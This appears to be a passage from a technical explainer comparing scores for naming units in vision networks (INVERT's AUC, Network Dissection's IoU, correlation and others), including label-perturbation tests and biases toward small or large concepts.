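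The method picks the best name from a long list, so a name can easily reach significance by chance. Bykov and colleagues used 1,000 ImageNet classes and 473 broader categories. For a unit with random activations, about 74 of these 1,473 concepts would have a p-value below 0.05, and they don't describe a correction for this. In the ImageNet validation set, which has 50 images per class, the best of 1,000 classes would reach an AUC of about 0.63 by chance if the classes were independent, so names with an AUC above 0.9 are very unlikely to be accidents.

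A name can pass a significance test and still be wrong. INVERT named one unit of a ResNet18 "African chameleon". When the researchers added images with Chinese and Latin watermarks, INVERT named the same unit "Chinese text", with an AUC of 0.99. The test had shown that the unit was associated with African chameleons, but not that this was the best description.

### Comparisons between INVERT and Network Dissection

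Bykov and colleagues compared the two methods on output units, whose correct names are known from the network's training task. In three ImageNet classifiers, INVERT named 73% to 87% of the units correctly, compared with 19% to 20% for Network Dissection. In two segmentation networks, both methods named at least 95% of the units correctly.

The comparison on classifiers puts Network Dissection at a disadvantage. An output unit of a classifier has one value per image and no activation map, so it can match the masks, which came from boxes drawn around objects, only by chance. The usual 0.5% threshold would also select 100 of the 20,000 test images, while the average class has only 20. The segmentation networks do produce maps, so they are a fairer test of the two scores.

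The researchers also compared the names in hidden layers of two networks trained on Places. The table gives averages over all units in each layer, for single-concept names.

| Layer | IoU of Network Dissection's name | IoU of INVERT's name | AUC of Network Dissection's name | AUC of INVERT's name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, layer 4 | 0.058 | 0.006 | 0.84 | 0.90 |
| ResNet18, layer 3 | 0.012 | 0.001 | 0.55 | 0.88 |
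| DenseNet161, features | 0.036 | 0.002 | 0.74 | 0.89 |
| DenseNet161, dense block 4 | 0.015 | 0.001 | 0.69 | 0.90 |

Each method does best on the score it maximises. In the third layer of ResNet18, Network Dissection's names have an average AUC of 0.55, barely better than guessing. Most of these names have an IoU far below the 0.04 cut-off, so Network Dissection would not count their units as detectors. Among concepts with an IoU above zero, the correlation between IoU and AUC averaged only 0.21 to 0.34, depending on the layer.

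Unit 205 in that layer is an extreme case. Its name is "car" by IoU and "ocean" by AUC. "Ocean" has an IoU of 0, yet some of the images that activate the unit most strongly show the ocean.

This is possible because INVERT averages the activation map, while Network Dissection keeps only the locations above a threshold. Suppose an ocean photograph has activations of 3, 3, 3 and 3 at four locations, and a street photograph has 9, 0, 0 and 0. The ocean photograph has the higher average, 3 against 2.25, but with a threshold of 5, only the street photograph contributes to the unit mask.

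Bykov and colleagues treat the case as evidence against IoU, and it does show that a high threshold can hide a broad, moderate response. But the name depends on how the method summarises each map as well as on the score. If INVERT had used the maximum of each map instead of the average, the street photograph would rank first in this example.

### Why INVERT favours small concepts

Suppose the all-green unit is inactive on 400 of the 8,000 green pixels. Its AUC for "green" is then 0.975, even if no non-green pixel activates it. With the activations used earlier, a small concept, such as a golf green that covers 50 pixels, all among those that activate the unit most strongly, would have an AUC of 0.998. AUC does not penalise "golf green" for leaving out almost everything that activates the unit.

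Bykov and colleagues observed this preference for small concepts in four ImageNet networks. The highest AUC typically belonged to a single class, which covers only 0.1% of the images. They therefore let the researcher set a minimum for the share of images that a label covers. For unit 88 of a ResNet18, labels with a higher minimum were broader but had a lower AUC:

| Label for unit 88 | Share of images | AUC |
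|---|---|---|
| recreational vehicle OR trailer truck OR garbage truck | 0.3% | 0.96 |
| recreational vehicle OR truck AND NOT pickup | 0.7% | 0.92 |
| public transport OR motor vehicle AND NOT car | 1.6% | 0.82 |

The minimum prevents very narrow labels, but the researcher has to decide how broad a label should be. AUC itself offers no guidance.

Combining concepts makes the problem worse. In the Places networks, the average AUC rose from about 0.9 for single concepts to more than 0.995 for combinations of two. Some of this gain probably comes from combinations that apply to only a few images. A label that applies only to the most strongly activating image has an AUC of 1, whatever the image shows.

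INVERT also has difficulty with colours, because it normally excludes labels that apply to more than half of the images, and the average colour in Broden occurs in about 94% of them. If green is as widespread as the average colour, INVERT could not name a unit "green" using labels that record only whether a colour is present. It would need a label such as "mostly green".

Rare concepts also make the scores less certain. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, derived limits on how far a score measured on a sample of images can lie from its true value. For AUC, the limit is

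$$\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta)}{2\,\rho\,(1-\rho)\,n}}$$

where $n$ is the number of images, $\rho$ is the share that contain the concept and $\delta$ is the accepted chance of a larger error. For a class with 50 of 50,000 images and $\delta = 0.05$, the AUC could be off by 0.19. These are worst-case limits, and typical errors are much smaller.

For IoU, the error limit depends on the number of images that activate the unit or contain the concept, so adding images with neither does not lower it. If 250 images activate the unit and 50 contain the concept, the IoU could be off by about 0.08, which is larger than many published scores. Accuracy, the share of all images on which the unit and the concept agree, has a limit of only 0.006, but that precision is of little use if the score can't tell good names from bad ones.

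Yan and colleagues also propose repeating the naming on random resamples of the images and reporting a set of likely names. This would reveal a near tie between "green" and "grass", but not a size effect that favours "grass" in every resample.

### The missing-labels and extra-labels tests

Oikarinen and colleagues used two simple tests to compare 18 scores, starting each test from a unit and its correct concept. The missing-labels test removes a random half of the concept's labels, which makes the concept too narrow. The extra-labels test adds labels to random inputs until the concept has twice as many labels, which makes it too broad. A reliable score should fall in both tests.

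In one example, there are six pictures of animals, and a unit is active on the two dogs and the cat. "Pet" and "animal" both have a precision of 1, though "animal" is too broad. "Pet", "dog" and "cat" all have a recall of 1, though "dog" and "cat" are too narrow. Only "pet" has an IoU of 1.

The tests covered vision and language models in eight settings. The table shows the share of units for which each score, rescaled to range from 0 to 1, fell by more than 0.001. A score passed if this share exceeded 90% on average, both for real units and for simulated units that match their concept perfectly. The last column is from a separate test, in which 1 means that every correct pair of unit and name scored higher than every incorrect pair.

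| Score | Fell with missing labels | Fell with extra labels | Passed | Separating correct names from incorrect ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 99.4% | 99.9% | yes | 0.88 |
| Cosine | 99.5% | 99.3% | yes | 0.87 |
| AUPRC, concept as predictor | 95.6% | 99.5% | yes | 0.84 |
| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% | yes | 0.81 |
| F1 | 93.7% | 99.8% | yes | 0.81 |
| Recall | 45.7% | 99.8% | no | 0.80 |
| AUC, concept as predictor | 95.0% | 59.2% | no | 0.77 |
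| AUC, unit as detector | 52.8% | 100.0% | no | 0.76 |
| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% | no | 0.72 |
| Precision | 98.7% | 0.0% | no | 0.67 |

Oikarinen and colleagues treat the concept as the predictor, so their "recall" is precision in this table, and their "precision" is recall. INVERT uses AUC with the unit as detector, which Oikarinen and colleagues call "inverse AUC". This score fails the missing-labels test, which is consistent with its bias toward narrow concepts. A random half of a concept's images ranks nearly the same against the rest as the full set does, so the AUC hardly changes.

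Lift was not among the 18 scores, but it would fail the missing-labels test, because removing a random half of the labels halves both $a$ and $s$ on average and so leaves $a/s$ the same. IoU divided by its size ceiling would fail the extra-labels test for the green unit, because the unit mask remains inside the enlarged concept.

Most failures occur when a concept is rare. If a concept is present in 0.1% of the inputs, doubling the number of inputs labeled with it changes the labels of only 0.1% of the inputs, so a score that counts correct negatives barely changes. When the simulated concepts covered at least 10% of the inputs, nearly all the scores passed the extra-labels test, except precision.

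Correlation passes when computed on all the inputs or a random sample, but it fails the extra-labels test if half of the sample consists of the most strongly activating inputs. The score then resembles precision, which considers only active inputs. Raters also measure something close to precision when they approve or reject a name after looking at a unit's top images. This requires labels only for those images, but a name that is too broad can get full approval.

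### Units with known meaning

The last column of the table comes from a test by Oikarinen and colleagues on units whose meaning is known, such as the output units of classifiers. In ten settings, they scored every unit-concept pair and measured how well each score separated correct pairs from incorrect ones. Correlation was best on average, followed by cosine and AUPRC.

They suggest that correlation and cosine do better than IoU partly because a unit mask discards the differences between activations. It is also hard to find one threshold that suits every unit. They caution that output units may differ systematically from hidden units, so the ranking might not hold for hidden units, which researchers most want to name.

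A good result on one score doesn't guarantee a good result on another. *LINE* (2026), which uses a language model to propose and refine names, evaluates them partly by AUC and by the difference in average activation between images with and without the concept. Both measures correlate only weakly with the correlation score for the same names. Names selected for a high AUC therefore need a separate check.

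### Why IoU passes and can still choose "grass"

IoU passes the tests of Oikarinen and colleagues but can still name the all-green unit "grass". This can happen because the tests mainly change the labels of one concept and do not check whether another concept of a different size would score higher.

For the green unit, "green" has an IoU of 0.0625. Removing half of the green labels lowers it to 250/4,250, or 0.059, and doubling them lowers it to 500/16,000, or 0.031. IoU therefore passes both tests, although "grass" still scores higher, at 0.087.

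Removing pixels at random also differs from actually changing the concept. A random quarter of the green pixels would contain 2,000 pixels, as many as grass, but on average only 125 would be active, giving an IoU of 0.053. Grass contains 200 active pixels because the unit's strongest responses are more concentrated there, which is enough to give it the higher score.

IoU would even fail the missing-labels test if the concept were large enough. If the unit mask lies entirely inside the concept, removing half the labels lowers the IoU by

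$$\frac{m}{s} - \frac{m}{s+m} = \frac{m^2}{s(s+m)}$$

When a unit's mask covers 0.5% of the pixels, this is less than 0.001 once the concept covers more than about 16% of them. IoU then behaves almost like recall, and recall fails the test. This doesn't happen with the study's simulated units because each one is active on exactly the inputs that contain its concept.

IoU can also do poorly in the missing-labels test on real units. For the output units of a ResNet-18 trained on Places, IoU fell for only 57% of the units, while correlation fell for 99%. We would expect this if the chosen threshold made the unit masks much smaller than the concepts. IoU passed the test overall because the researchers averaged the eight settings.

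Two of the eight settings used hidden units, for which nobody knows the correct concept. In those settings, the concept with the highest IoU at a 0.5% threshold counted as correct. If a unit that responds to green had its highest IoU with "grass", then "grass" would have counted as correct, and the test could not have revealed the mistake.

Oikarinen and colleagues did make concepts of different sizes compete in two other experiments. In one, they replaced the random labels with real broader and narrower classes from WordNet. For units that represent a broad class, they compared the class's score with that of its largest subclass. With the subclass, correlation fell for every unit, but for 8.4% of them IoU did not fall by the required amount, so the narrower name scored about as high as the correct one, or higher.

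The other experiment started with 1,000 ImageNet classes, each with the same number of images, then added 400 units for broader classes along with their names. The table shows how well each score separated correct names from incorrect ones.

| Score | 1,000 classes of equal size | With 400 broader classes added |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| Cosine | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| IoU and F1 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
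| Recall | 1.00 | 0.86 |
| Precision | 1.00 | 0.08 |

All five scores are nearly perfect when the concepts have the same size. When the candidate names include both broad and narrow concepts, precision fails almost completely, and IoU does much better but not as well as correlation. The researchers tuned the threshold for each setting, whereas Network Dissection uses 0.5% for every unit, so concept size may distort its names more than these figures indicate.
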